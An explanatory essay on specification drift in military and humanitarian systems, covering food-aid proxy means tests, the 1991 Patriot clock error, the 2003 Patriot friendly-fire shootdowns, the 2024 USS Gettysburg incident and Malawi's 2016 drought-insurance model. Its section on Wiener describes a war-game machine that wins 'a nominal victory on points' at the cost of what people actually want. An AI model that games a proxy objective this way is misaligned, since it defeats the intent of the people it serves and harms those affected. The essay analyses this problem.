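# How military and humanitarian machines come to differ from what was intended

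## What a specification is, and how a machine can depart from what was wanted

A specification is an explicit statement of what a system must do. It may be a list of written requirements, a set of rules, a threshold, or a formula whose value a computer is programmed to increase. Armies and aid agencies rely on specifications whenever they hand part of their work to a machine, such as a missile battery that picks out incoming rockets or a program that ranks families for food aid. The machine carries out the specification. Anything the people who ordered it wanted but didn't write down affects its behaviour only if someone who worked on it later had the same idea and built it in.

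Drift is the difference between what a system does and what its commissioner intended. It can exist from the first day or arise later as conditions or uses change. The commissioner is the body, such as an army or an aid agency, that orders or pays for the system and whose goals it should serve. The designer is the person or company that turns those goals into a working system, and the operator uses it in the field. The people affected are those whom the system feeds, passes over, protects or strikes. They seldom have a say in the specification, and in a famine or a war they often have no good way to report that it has gone wrong.

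Writers on artificial intelligence tend to treat the commissioner and the designer as one party. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a series of briefs from a research centre at Georgetown University, defines specification in machine learning as the task of conveying to a system exactly what its designers want it to do. It compares the difficulty with the principal–agent problem in economics, where one person delegates a task to another whose understanding or incentives may differ. In military and humanitarian work, the task is delegated at least twice. The commissioner has to explain what it wants to the designer, usually through a contract, which can never list every contingency, and the designer then has to convey this to the machine. If the designer is given the wrong idea of what the commissioner wants, conveying that idea perfectly to the machine will not correct the mistake.

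### One order, followed into the field

Suppose an aid agency, during a drought, gives the order "deliver food to the households most in need" in a district of 20,000 households. The order leaves out much of what the director who signs it wants. She wants nobody to starve before the harvest. She would want a family that arrived last week to count, and she would be dismayed if the lists set neighbours against each other. All of this is part of her intent, including what she would think of only if asked.

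Her programme officer has money for 4,000 rations a month, so the written requirement becomes to supply a full ration each month to the 4,000 poorest households in the district. A contractor can price that requirement and an auditor can check it. But it now measures poverty instead of hunger, and a hungry family may not count as poor if, for instance, it owns a herd that nobody will buy. It also replaces "most in need" with a number set by the budget. And because it counts households instead of people, it overlooks a hungry grandmother in a comfortable house.

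The budget pressure in this invented case is ordinary. In the countries that the World Food Programme supports, the number of people facing acute food insecurity rose from 135 million in 2019 to over 319 million in 2025, according to WFP's (2026) summary of its evaluation of how it chooses recipients. WFP distinguishes targeting, which selects people by programme objectives and assessed needs, from prioritization, which decides who within that group gets help when there is not enough. WFP reports that the evaluators judged its general framework largely fit for purpose but found limited strategic direction on how to prioritize under pressure. They also found that country offices rarely documented or communicated why they chose their method, as WFP told its Executive Board in February 2026. So a designer who receives "the 4,000 poorest households" may have no record of whether the number was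 based on need or on a shortage of cash.

Next the designer has to make "poorest" computable. Few families in such a district have payslips or tax records, and the usual answer is a proxy means test. Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock, in *Moving targets*, describe it as a rudimentary use of machine learning: a short list of household characteristics goes in, and a prediction of whether the household is poor comes out. Social programmes in at least fifty low- and middle-income countries use one, according to *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026). In its simplest form the rule is a weighted sum,

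$$s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_kx_k$$

where each $x$ is an answer on a form (roofing material, number of animals, people per room) and each $w$ is a weight that the designer estimated from a smaller survey that did measure what families consume. A household whose predicted consumption $s$ falls below a cut-off gets the ration. Each $x$ is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing that matters. Anything without an $x$ cannot influence the result, however plain it is to a visitor standing in the yard.

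More of the intent can be lost when the rule is applied in the district. Enumerators filled in the forms in March, but the trucks come in August. The survey team missed two herders' camps. The distribution point is nine kilometres from the farthest village, and the software records a ration as delivered when a clerk scans a card, whoever is holding it. The operator sometimes restores part of the intent that earlier steps removed. For example, a clerk who knows the families may slip a sack to one that the list left out.

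Now suppose a careful revisit finds that the list included 2,600 of the 4,000 neediest households. The other 1,400 are exclusion errors, households the programme should have included but did not. Because the number of rations is fixed, there must also be 1,400 inclusion errors, households that got food ahead of needier ones. The software's log still records all 4,000 rations as delivered.

### Passing the test and failing the purpose

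Software engineers have a fairly exact account of how a correct program can depart from what was wanted. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, defined requirements as conditions on the environment, meaning the world outside the machine. A specification is a restricted form of requirement that gives a programmer enough information to build the machine with no further knowledge of that environment. Zave, who developed the framework with him, goes further and writes that for requirements the environment is "the only thing". The restriction makes division of labour possible, but a programmer who can finish the job without knowing why a form has a question about roofs will also not notice when the question stops making sense.

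Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, sets out how the pieces fit. Call the requirement $R$, the specification $S$, and the domain properties $D$, which are the things that hold in the world whether or not anyone builds the machine. The case for any system then has the form

$$D \wedge S \Rightarrow R$$

In the food example, $R$ is that the neediest households eat, and $S$ is that every household below the cut-off gets a ration. For $S$ to ensure $R$, $D$ must include the assumptions that low scores go with hunger, that the March answers still hold in August, and that whoever collects the sack takes it home. If any part of $D$ is false, the program can fully satisfy $S$ while $R$ fails.

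Verification is checking that a system meets its specification. Validation is checking that a system which does so also does what people wanted in real use. NASA's testing guidance summarizes verification as "Was the end product realized right?" and validation as "Was the right end product realized?" According to the guidance, engineers and technicians usually run verification tests with instruments in a controlled environment, while validation needs realistic conditions and typical users.

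Easterbrook, borrowing an example from Jackson, describes the software that controls reverse thrust, the setting that makes an aircraft's engines push backwards to slow it after landing. Reverse thrust is very dangerous in the air, so the requirement is that the pilot can engage it only when the aircraft is moving on the runway. The software cannot detect this directly, but it receives pulses from a sensor on the wheels, so the specification is to enable reverse thrust if and only if the wheel pulses are on. This assumes that the wheels turn if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway. A tester can switch the pulses on and off in every mode of the software, get the correct response each time, and report that the software meets its specification. But an aircraft that lands lightly on a wet runway can move along it without its wheels turning. Easterbrook connects the example to a Lufthansa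 flight that landed in Warsaw on 14 September 1993. The flight computer did not detect the touchdown, the pilot could not engage reverse thrust, and the aircraft overran the runway and caught fire, and two people died. Easterbrook adds that several factors contributed to the accident.

Verification is also easier to settle than validation. Easterbrook points out that whether a program satisfies a precise specification is an objective question, which a computer may be able to answer. Validation always involves judgement about what is true of the world and what people need, so two competent reviewers can disagree. A project short of time is therefore more likely to finish verification than validation.

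Scukanec and van Gaasbeek (2011) also recommend verifying and validating the requirements themselves before anybody builds anything. Verifying a requirement means checking whether it is correct and complete as a requirement, and validating it means checking whether it represents what the customer needs. "The 4,000 poorest households" is clear and countable, so it does well on verification, but it has a problem with validation.

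### Four sources of drift

**A poor proxy** is wrong from the start. If an earlier charity gave tin sheets to the poorest villages, a tin roof no longer shows that a family is comfortable, and a formula that assumes it does will pass over poor families from the first month. A designer can catch this before launch by properly measuring consumption in a sample of households and comparing it with their scores.

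**A hidden assumption** is a condition that the design depends on but that nobody recorded or checks. It may hold for years. Easterbrook imagines a password system that works in an office, where staff keep their passwords to themselves. The same software fails completely in a home for the elderly, where residents share passwords because they cannot remember their own. If the designer had written the assumption down, it would have limited where the system could be installed.

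A rule that was once accurate can become inaccurate when **conditions change after it is designed**. In Burkina Faso, Hillebrecht and colleagues compared a proxy means test with community selection, in which villagers rank their neighbours. *A hybrid approach to targeting social assistance* (2022) reports that the test was better at identifying poor households at first. Both methods became less accurate over time, but the test did so faster, and after one year the villagers' rankings were more accurate, partly because villagers implicitly gave weight to traits that better predicted future poverty.

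Researchers at the World Bank describe how a related technique, which estimates poverty from survey data, can fail in a sudden shock. Welfare can drop sharply while housing, assets, education and household size barely move, so a model that uses those inputs predicts no change. They found that more sophisticated algorithms fail in much the same way, because the inputs don't reflect the drop. This is some evidence that a more sophisticated model would not fix the problem, although the finding concerns estimates for whole populations and not the choice of individual families.

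**The use of a machine can change after design** even if the machine and its surroundings stay the same. Suppose the agency's funds halve and an official lowers the cut-off to pick 2,000 households from the 4,000. The official is now using the score for what WFP calls prioritization instead of targeting, and nobody tested it for that. A formula that separates poor families from comfortable ones tolerably well may be almost useless for telling very poor families from slightly poorer ones.

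Real cases seldom fall under a single heading. The failure of a Patriot missile battery in 1991 involved both a changed use and a hidden assumption about the clock. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation by the audit office of the United States Congress, reports that the designers had planned for Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles in Europe. They had also expected the unit to be mobile and to run for only a few hours in one place. In the Gulf War the Army set batteries up in largely permanent positions and used them, for the first time, against Iraqi Scud missiles.

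To follow a missile, the Patriot's computer calculates a "range gate", the patch of sky where the radar should look next, from the target's speed and the time of the last detection. The computer counted time in tenths of a second and converted the count to a real number with 24 bits of precision. The converted time was slightly short, and the error grew with the count. After one hour the time was 0.0034 seconds short and the gate was about 7 metres off. After 20 hours the gate was about 137 metres off, and beyond roughly that point the target lay outside it. After 100 hours the error was 0.3433 seconds, less than a ten-millionth of a second per tick, and the gate was 687 metres off. On 25 February 1991 a battery at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, had been running for over 100 hours. It did not engage an incoming Scud, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers.

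### Two meanings of "designer oversight"

"Designer oversight" can mean something the designer overlooked or supervision by the designer. A failure "due to designer oversight" may therefore have come from an omission or from too little supervision, so it is safer to write "omission" or "supervision".

Dhahran involved both. The omission was a time calculation that lost accuracy the longer the system ran, and the system had no firm limit on its running time. The Patriot Project Office in Alabama provided supervision, changing the software six times during the conflict as reports came in. On 11 February it received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. It released a corrected version on 16 February, and on 21 February it warned users that "very long run times" could throw off the targeting. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, a day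 after the attack. GAO notes that switching the system off and on again, which takes 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock.

### Wiener's argument of 1960

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), had described the general pattern three decades earlier. His *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) began by arguing that a machine can produce things nobody put into it, so people cannot assume they will always be able to step in. His evidence was a program that played checkers. It kept a record of past games, adjusted the weight it gave to each feature of the board to fit the games it had won, and after 10 to 20 hours of play could beat the man who had programmed it.

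He then turned to nuclear war. Nobody can train a machine on real nuclear wars, since a sufficient number of them would leave no one to train it, and the weapons would in any case have changed by then. The designers would have to use a war game, as staff colleges do with officers, and a war game needs rules for who has won. If those rules do not match what the country actually wants, Wiener wrote, the machine may well find a policy that wins "a nominal victory on points" at the cost of everything the country cares about, its survival included. In the vocabulary above, the points are a proxy. This part of the argument does not depend on learning at all, and the 4,000 scanned cards are a small victory of the same kind. (Computer scientists have since proved a theorem about incomplete objectives that makes one version of it exact.)

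Wiener next claimed that programming of this sort deprives the designer and operator of "an effective understanding of many of the stages" by which the machine reaches its conclusions. They may then fail to foresee harm outside the game. The claim fits programs that set their own weights, like the checkers player. It fits a proxy means test less well, because anyone can read the weights. For such tests, the reasons for the weights and the cut-off tend to be missing, and WFP's evaluators seldom found records of that sort.

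His last point was that people may act too late to stop a machine. They need a working switch and also the information that it is time to use it. Wiener compared the lack of that information to ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles are sound but he can no longer sense their position, so he cannot stand. Much of this passage concerns machines that act faster than people can follow, but his best example unfolds over months. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. Correction can also come too late because problems go unreported, as when excluded families never appear in a delivery log, or because the remedy is waiting for a place on a wartime transport, as it was before Dhahran. Wiener concluded that where people cannot interfere efficiently once the machine has started,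 they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they desire "and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

He had no military case to cite. He reasoned mainly from board games, and also from the sorcerer's apprentice and other tales of magic that follows instructions literally. The essay is better read as a description of a mechanism than as evidence of how often it operates.

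### Drift, or somebody's decision

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the checkers program, answered in the same journal a few months later. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seems to have are the human programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the passage. Two decades later, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) still called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified". He also quoted Wiener's 1952 statement that the dangers of the machine were those of "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", which is close to Samuel's own view.

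Samuel's argument does not rule out drift as a mechanism. He describes a single programmer whose intentions go in and come out, but an army or an aid agency is not the programmer, and a machine can carry out the programmer's intentions exactly and still differ from what the commissioner wanted. On responsibility, his argument is the main objection to the whole idea of drift. "The system drifted" names no person, and it can cover a choice as well as an ordinary mistake, such as a survey team skipping two camps because the road was bad. When the result was chosen, the machine has not departed from what was wanted. This is true when the household in place 4,001 goes without food because the agency knew it had money for only 4,000 rations, and when an official adopts a formula that he knows misses herders because he finds them troublesome.

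Before calling any case drift, we have to answer some questions. Does evidence from before the failure show that the commissioner wanted something different? Earlier evidence is needed because almost everyone remembers afterwards having wanted the right thing. Did the machine follow its specification, did it break, or did an operator ignore the instructions? Who knew about the gap, since when, and what could they have done about it?

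Drift is a fair description of the Dhahran failure until 11 February, when the Israeli data arrived. The Army plainly wanted its batteries to stop Scuds, and GAO records no earlier warning about long running times. Even in that period human choice played some part, because American commanders had declined to attach data recorders for fear of causing a shutdown, and so had less chance of spotting the fault. After 11 February the word fits badly, because officials knew that accuracy fell with running time. They treated the Israeli experience as an exception, presumed that no one would run a battery long enough for it to fail, and did not use the figures they had to work out the limit, which was about 20 hours. The 21 February warning about "very long" running times did not say how long that was.

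## Patriot missile batteries in Iraq in 2003, and a target definition that was too broad

In 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran failed to fire at a missile. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries fired on two allied aircraft after their computers reported incoming missiles, killing three airmen. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* put the cost of improving the system between the wars at $3 billion.

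The first aircraft lost was a Royal Air Force Tornado, serial number ZG710, and its loss is the better documented of the two. The computer applied its definition of a target correctly, but the definition also fitted a friendly aircraft coming in to land.

### From a radar track to a launch

A Patriot battery has a radar, a set of launchers and a control station where the crew sits. The radar follows each object in the sky as a "track". The computer works out the object's height, speed and path, and compares them with stored criteria for different kinds of object. A tactical ballistic missile, such as a Scud, is a short-range rocket that follows an arc to its target. An anti-radiation missile is built to hit radars, such as the Patriot's, by homing in on the signals they give off.

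The battery also sends out a radio query called identification friend or foe (IFF), and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies with a code. All coalition aircraft in Iraq used an unencrypted code called Mode 1, and there was an encrypted form called Mode 4. A hostile missile doesn't reply, so the Patriot's programmers made the lack of a reply one of the signs of a missile, but an aircraft with a broken transponder doesn't reply either.

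When a track meets the criteria, a symbol for that kind of object appears on the crew's screen. The crew then follows the rules of engagement, which set out when they may fire. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reported that Patriots had no assigned role against aircraft in Iraq in 2003. Their job was to stop ballistic missiles, and they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. A crew was therefore not supposed to fire at a track marked as an aircraft, but could fire at the same track if the computer marked it as an anti-radiation missile.

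Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who began studying Patriot in the late 1970s, describes its two firing modes in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode, the battery holds its fire until an operator authorizes the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, in air that friendly aircraft also use. The Army first told crews not to use automatic mode, but they began using it against Scuds in 1991 because a ballistic missile leaves too little time for a person to manage each step.

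### The loss of ZG710

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, the Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry. The pilot had just begun his descent and was at about 18,000 feet. As the aircraft descended, its flight profile met the Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile.

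A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. The battery sent an IFF query and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired. Their missile killed both men aboard the Tornado, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's path changed if the crew had delayed.

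The track had met every criterion that the programmers had written. They had based the criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, which made them broad enough to include an aircraft that was following the published speed and height procedures for returning to a coalition base. The board considered that the criteria "should have been much tauter" and based on the known threat from Iraq. Narrower criteria might have let through an Iraqi weapon that intelligence had missed. Testing the broad criteria against the return procedures might have exposed the overlap before the war.

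The board concluded that a reply from the transponder would have prevented both the classification and the shot. Ground crew had checked the transponder before the engines started and found it working, but they tested only Mode 4. The board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that might not have shown in the cockpit. There was a procedure for flying home with a failed transponder, but the crew could use it only if they knew theirs had failed.

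The battery had problems of its own. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached its battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The crew had a poor picture of the airspace around them, and with a better one, the board judged, they would have been more likely to recognize the Tornado as friendly. The battery's Mode 4 equipment worked, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes, possibly because of the same weak link. (If the Tornado's transponder had no power, a Mode 1 query might have gone unanswered as well.)

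The board listed eight contributory factors. Besides the criteria, the transponder, the missing codes and the battery's isolation, it named the rules of engagement, the firing doctrine and training, the routing of aircraft, and the instructions for flying without IFF, which it found misleading. The planners who wrote the return procedures hadn't accounted for where the Patriots were or where their missiles could reach.

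US Central Command, which ran the war, reached a narrower conclusion. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), its investigators found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, and they found no negligence. Officials attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's transponder. The British board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules, but found them not robust enough to stop a battery from classifying a friendly aircraft as a missile and shooting it down. Checking that a crew followed procedure is a form of verification, and it does not establish whether the procedure was adequate.

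### An F-16 and an F/A-18

On 24 March a Patriot battery south of Najaf locked its radar onto an American F-16. The pilot fired first, with a radar-seeking missile, and disabled the battery without hurting anyone. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, told the Los Angeles Times that the pilot may have mistaken the Patriot for an Iraqi launcher.

After the Tornado was lost, commanders ordered their launchers to standby so that someone would check again before a battery fired. On 2 April that precaution contributed to another death. In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference between radars produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only for the batteries to prepare, but they were in automatic mode, so a launcher that became ready would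 fire. The interceptors were PAC-3s, a newer type that searches for its target with its own radar as it closes in. With no missile there, they found a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. UPI (2003) reported that White had written in his last e-mail home that avoiding Patriots was one of his main worries.

Other accounts of the launch differ, but in every version the people at the consoles accepted the missile track as real. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a 2019 report by the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organization, which says the system recommended firing and the operator approved "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that Central Command's published summary found that soldiers had broken standard launch procedures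 but gave no details. Hawley says an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, which he thought unfair. In Ricks (2004), *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, a Central Command spokeswoman said that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board called Patriot's missile defence in Iraq "a substantial success". The United States deployed up to 40 fire units and its allies 22 more. These units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Other sensors confirmed eight of the intercepts, and the board judged the ninth a probable success. On this evidence, the settings suited the threat they were designed for.

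The batteries were poorly suited to air traffic other than missiles. They ran largely automatically and their operators had learned to trust the software, which the board described as "a design that would be needed for heavy missile attacks". In thirty days the coalition flew about 41,000 flights. The board gives the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles as 4,000 to 1, though its own figures work out to about 4,600 to 1. According to the Los Angeles Times, no Iraqi aircraft flew during the war.

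Such a ratio changes what an alarm means. Let $m$ be the number of hostile missiles and $n$ the number of friendly flights. Let $h$ be the fraction of missiles that set off an alarm and $f$ the fraction of friendly flights that do so by mistake. The probability that an alarm is a real missile is then

$$P(\text{missile} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{hm}{hm + fn}$$

Suppose the system identifies every missile ($h = 1$) and mistakes one friendly flight in a thousand for a missile. These rates and the round numbers below are invented, though the second row is close to the ratio in Iraq.

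| Setting | Missiles | Friendly flights | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy missile attack | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% |
| A month with few missiles | 10 | 40,000 | 10 | 40 | 80% |
| The same month with one missile | 1 | 40,000 | 1 | 40 | 98% |

With the same machine, a crew that trusts every alarm does very well in the first row but would be wrong four times out of five in the second. In the second row, false alarms outnumber true ones whenever the error rate is above one in 4,000. Even an error rate of one in 10,000 would produce four false alarms alongside the ten real ones. The third row is closer to what happened with the Tornado, because the crew saw an alarm specifically for an anti-radiation missile. Neither the British summary nor the Defense Science Board's mentions Iraq firing one. If Iraq fired none, every such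 alarm was false, however good the classifier was.

For the same reason, a missing IFF reply is weaker evidence that an aircraft is hostile than it looks. If one transponder in a hundred fails, 40,000 friendly flights include 400 that don't reply. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly". It also noted that many batteries could observe the same flight, which put the possible sightings of friendly aircraft in the millions. With two million sightings, an error rate of one in a million still produces two errors.

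The actual shots were better than the table might suggest. Of the eleven engagements in the official record, nine were against missiles and the other two destroyed aircraft. These figures count only shots, and neither summary gives the number of alarms.

A crew may still need to fire even when a high share of its alarms are false. A ballistic missile may carry a chemical warhead, a real concern in 2003, and a late shot at one may be useless. Waiting to see whether an anti-radiation missile was real put the battery at risk. Larry Lewis, who wrote the 2019 naval analysis, argues for accepting more risk to machines to gain time for identification. His argument has some support here, because the F-16's missile disabled a battery but injured no one, though a crew with a minute to decide could not have counted on that outcome.

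### Faulty equipment, poor training or bad design

Raytheon, which makes the Patriot, emphasized causes outside its product. In MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), a company spokesman quoted the Defense Science Board's remark that two of the main shortfalls, in identifying friendly forces and in sharing information about the airspace, went beyond the Patriot. The remark is accurate, but the board also identified a third shortfall, in the Patriot's own operating philosophy, displays and software.

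Equipment failure largely explains the loss of the Tornado, since a working transponder would have saved it. It cannot explain the loss of the F/A-18 in the same way if Hawley is right about the false track, because an object that did not exist had no transponder to reply. Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, suggested in 2005 that interference between neighbouring radars was creating false targets. John Pike, who ran the research group GlobalSecurity.org, blamed the Army's deployment of the batteries, saying it had never planned to operate so many so close together. If they were right, part of what looks like a design fault came from a change in how the system was used, as at Dhahran.

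The British board found that the crew that shot down the Tornado was fully trained. But the crew had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and its course had focused on generic threats instead of Iraqi ones or false alarms. More hours of the same training would probably not have helped. Hawley adds that the Army reduced both the training and the experience of its crews after 1991 because it believed automated systems required less of both.

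The broad criteria explain only the loss of the Tornado, and as far as anyone has shown, the radar interference explains only the loss of the F/A-18. In both cases, the Army had arranged training, rules and controls around the assumption that the computer's label was right, so a wrong label from any cause could lead to a launch. Psychologists call undue acceptance of a machine's output automation bias, but here the Army had also taught operators to accept the computer's label.

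Hawley warned against relying on automatic mode in a paper he drafted in 1992, and he recalls an investigator telling him after the war that he had predicted everything in it. This is his own account of his foresight, and he concedes that specialists in his field can predict the kinds of error people will make much better than their number or timing. The Defense Science Board offers firmer evidence that officials had some warning. The Board wrote that the poor performance of Mode 4 was "not exactly a surprise", because many training exercises had shown it, and that it remained puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. The Army plainly didn't want to shoot down allied aircraft, so drift is a fair word for what the machine did, but it is a poor excuse for leaving a known fault in the equipment that was supposed to tell friend from enemy.

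### What changed, and the shootdowns since

After the F/A-18 was lost, the US Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for seeking approval to be practical, so the order in effect took the Patriots out of the war. No more Iraqi missiles came. In Britain, the reviewing commander recommended an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure.

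The Army added more oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that training had not become much longer, and that similar incidents still occurred in tests when events departed from the script. According to Brookings, the Army's manual seventeen years after the Tornado's loss let crews engage aircraft only in manual mode, to reduce the risk of friendly fire. It still allowed automatic mode, and described its use against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles as typical. The manual-mode rule would not by itself have protected ZG710, because the computer had not labelled it an aircraft.

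Two decades later the US Navy shot down one of its own jets. Early on 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first jet's crew ejected before the missile hit, and the second missile narrowly missed. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes the Navy's investigation. Both jets were tagged "unknown" on the ship instead of "friendly", and its crew took them for anti-ship missiles fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni group then attacking shipping. Observers aboard wrongly believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed, and that their IFF equipment and Link 16, the data network that shares positions between ships and aircraft, were working.

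As in Kuwait, the people who depended on IFF had not noticed that it had failed. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes a naval officer who said that the fault was partly in software and also affected other types of ship. The Navy has since spent over $55 million correcting defects in Aegis, the combat system that such ships use. The cruiser was also poorly connected to the carrier group, having spent only seven of the previous 45 days with it and taken no part in planning that day's strikes.

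The published accounts of this incident, unlike those of the Patriot cases, do not blame a target definition that was too broad. The alarm was also more believable than the one in Kuwait, because the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023 and had launched drones and cruise missiles at the group that night.

The Navy judged its people more harshly than Central Command had judged the Patriot crew. Its investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent" on the information available to him, and he lost his command. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, wrote that he himself had failed to assess the accumulated risk from the state of the equipment and the crews' proficiency. The short summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists shortcomings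 in training, backup and cohesion but omits the IFF fault. By contrast, Central Command's announcement about the Tornado named the transponder and cleared the crew.

In March 2026, during fighting with Iran, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es over Kuwait. *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered* (Ryan) reported that all six crew members survived and that Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking at the time. In September, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported that the Congressional Research Service lists all three as losses to friendly fire. The listing does not show whether the mistake began with a computer's label, a failed query or a person.

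## Drought insurance in Malawi in 2016, and the wrong maize in the model

In 2016, millions of people in Malawi needed food after a drought, but Africa RiskView, the software that should have triggered an insurance payout, estimated that only about 20,000 did. Malawi's version of the model assumed that farmers planted a slow-growing maize, which many no longer did. The software belongs to African Risk Capacity (ARC), which the African Union set up in 2012 to help governments prepare for extreme weather. ARC consists of an agency that trains governments and an insurance company, ARC Ltd, that sells them cover.

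### Insurance that pays on an index

Ordinary crop insurance pays after someone has inspected the damage, which would take months across a whole country. Index insurance, also called parametric insurance, replaces the inspection with a measure both sides agree on beforehand, such as rainfall. The insurer pays if that measure crosses a threshold.

The main attraction of drought insurance is speed. Families who run short of food eat less, and then sell animals or land that they will need the following year. Oxford Policy Management (2025), a consultancy that evaluates ARC for the British government, says the aim is to help households before they reach that point. A conventional appeal to donors starts after the disaster and usually takes longer. Donors also see a large gap in insurance coverage. According to Wilhelm and Chaillet (2026), in *Climate risk insurance in Africa*, insurance covered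 about half of reported climate-related losses in high-income countries in 2023, but only 0.5 percent in Africa.

The weakness is basis risk, which means that the index is a proxy and can fail to match the losses people actually suffer. As the Food Security Portal points out, a farmer who loses a crop but gets no payout is worse off than if he had not bought the insurance, because he has also paid the premium. For a country, a missed trigger resembles an exclusion error in household targeting, except that it leaves everyone out at once.

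### From rainfall to a payout

Reeves (2017), in *The wrong model for resilience*, a critical report for the charity ActionAid, describes how the model worked in Malawi.

1. Satellites provide an estimate of the rain that fell in each ten-day period.
2. The model assumes that maize starts to grow after a ten-day period with 20 mm of rain. It then compares the water available in each period with what the crop needs at that stage. It assumes that the soil absorbs 95 percent of the rain, and it carries up to 50 mm of any surplus into the next period. The result is the water requirement satisfaction index, a measure of how far the season met the crop's need.
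3. The model compares the index in each district with a benchmark. Malawi's benchmark was the median of the previous five seasons, and only districts below it could count as affected.
4. For those districts, fixed data on how vulnerable the population is produce an estimate of the number of people affected.
5. The model converts that number into the cost of helping them. If the cost exceeds the threshold in the contract, ARC Ltd pays.

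Malawi's threshold was 1.39 million people or a response cost of $58.58 million, which works out at about $42 a person. By Reeves's calculation from ARC's data, the policy paid about 27 percent of any cost above the threshold, up to $30 million. In millions of dollars, for a modelled cost $C$ above 58.58,

$$\text{payout} = \min\{0.27\,(C - 58.58),\ 30\}$$

The length of the growing season matters in the second step because it determines which rain the model counts. The following example uses Malawi's contract terms, but the other figures are invented. Suppose that maize needs 40 mm of rain in every ten-day period. It gets that amount in each of the first four periods, nothing in the next three, and 40 mm in each period after that. Two million vulnerable people live in the area, and the benchmark stays at 70 percent.

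| | 90-day maize | 120-day maize |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-day periods counted | 9 | 12 |
| Water needed | 360 mm | 480 mm |
| Water received | 240 mm | 360 mm |
| Index | 67% | 75% |
| People counted as affected | 2 million | 0 |
| Modelled response cost | $84 million | $0 |
| Payout | $6.9 million | none |

The weather is the same in both columns. The longer season adds three wet periods at the end, which raise the index above the benchmark despite the dry spell. That late rain is no use to a farmer whose 90-day maize has already finished growing. It may not help a farmer with 120-day maize much either, if the dry spell came during flowering. Reeves notes that the model allowed for a crop needing more water at some stages than at others, but not for a shortage doing more damage at some stages.

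### The 2015/16 season

Malawi had already bought drought cover that never paid out. That four-year scheme, supported by Britain and the World Bank, used a national average as its index, so good rain in one region always cancelled out drought in another. Officials told Reeves that because of this experience they wanted ARC to insure regions separately, as it did for Kenya. ARC told him that the subject came up but nobody discussed it thoroughly. For the 2015/16 season, Malawi bought a single national policy designed to pay out in a one-in-five-year drought, for a premium of about $4.7 million.

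e-Pact's *Independent Evaluation of the African Risk Capacity (ARC)* (2017), by a consortium that Oxford Policy Management led, reconstructs what followed. The rains started late, and long dry spells came with unusual heat. Midway through the season, the model put the number of people affected at two million or four million (the evaluation gives both figures). Then several weeks of heavy rain brought the estimate down to about 20,000. In April 2016 Malawi's coordinator for ARC and other members of the national technical working group refused to sign the end-of-season report, because it did not match the ruined crops they could see.

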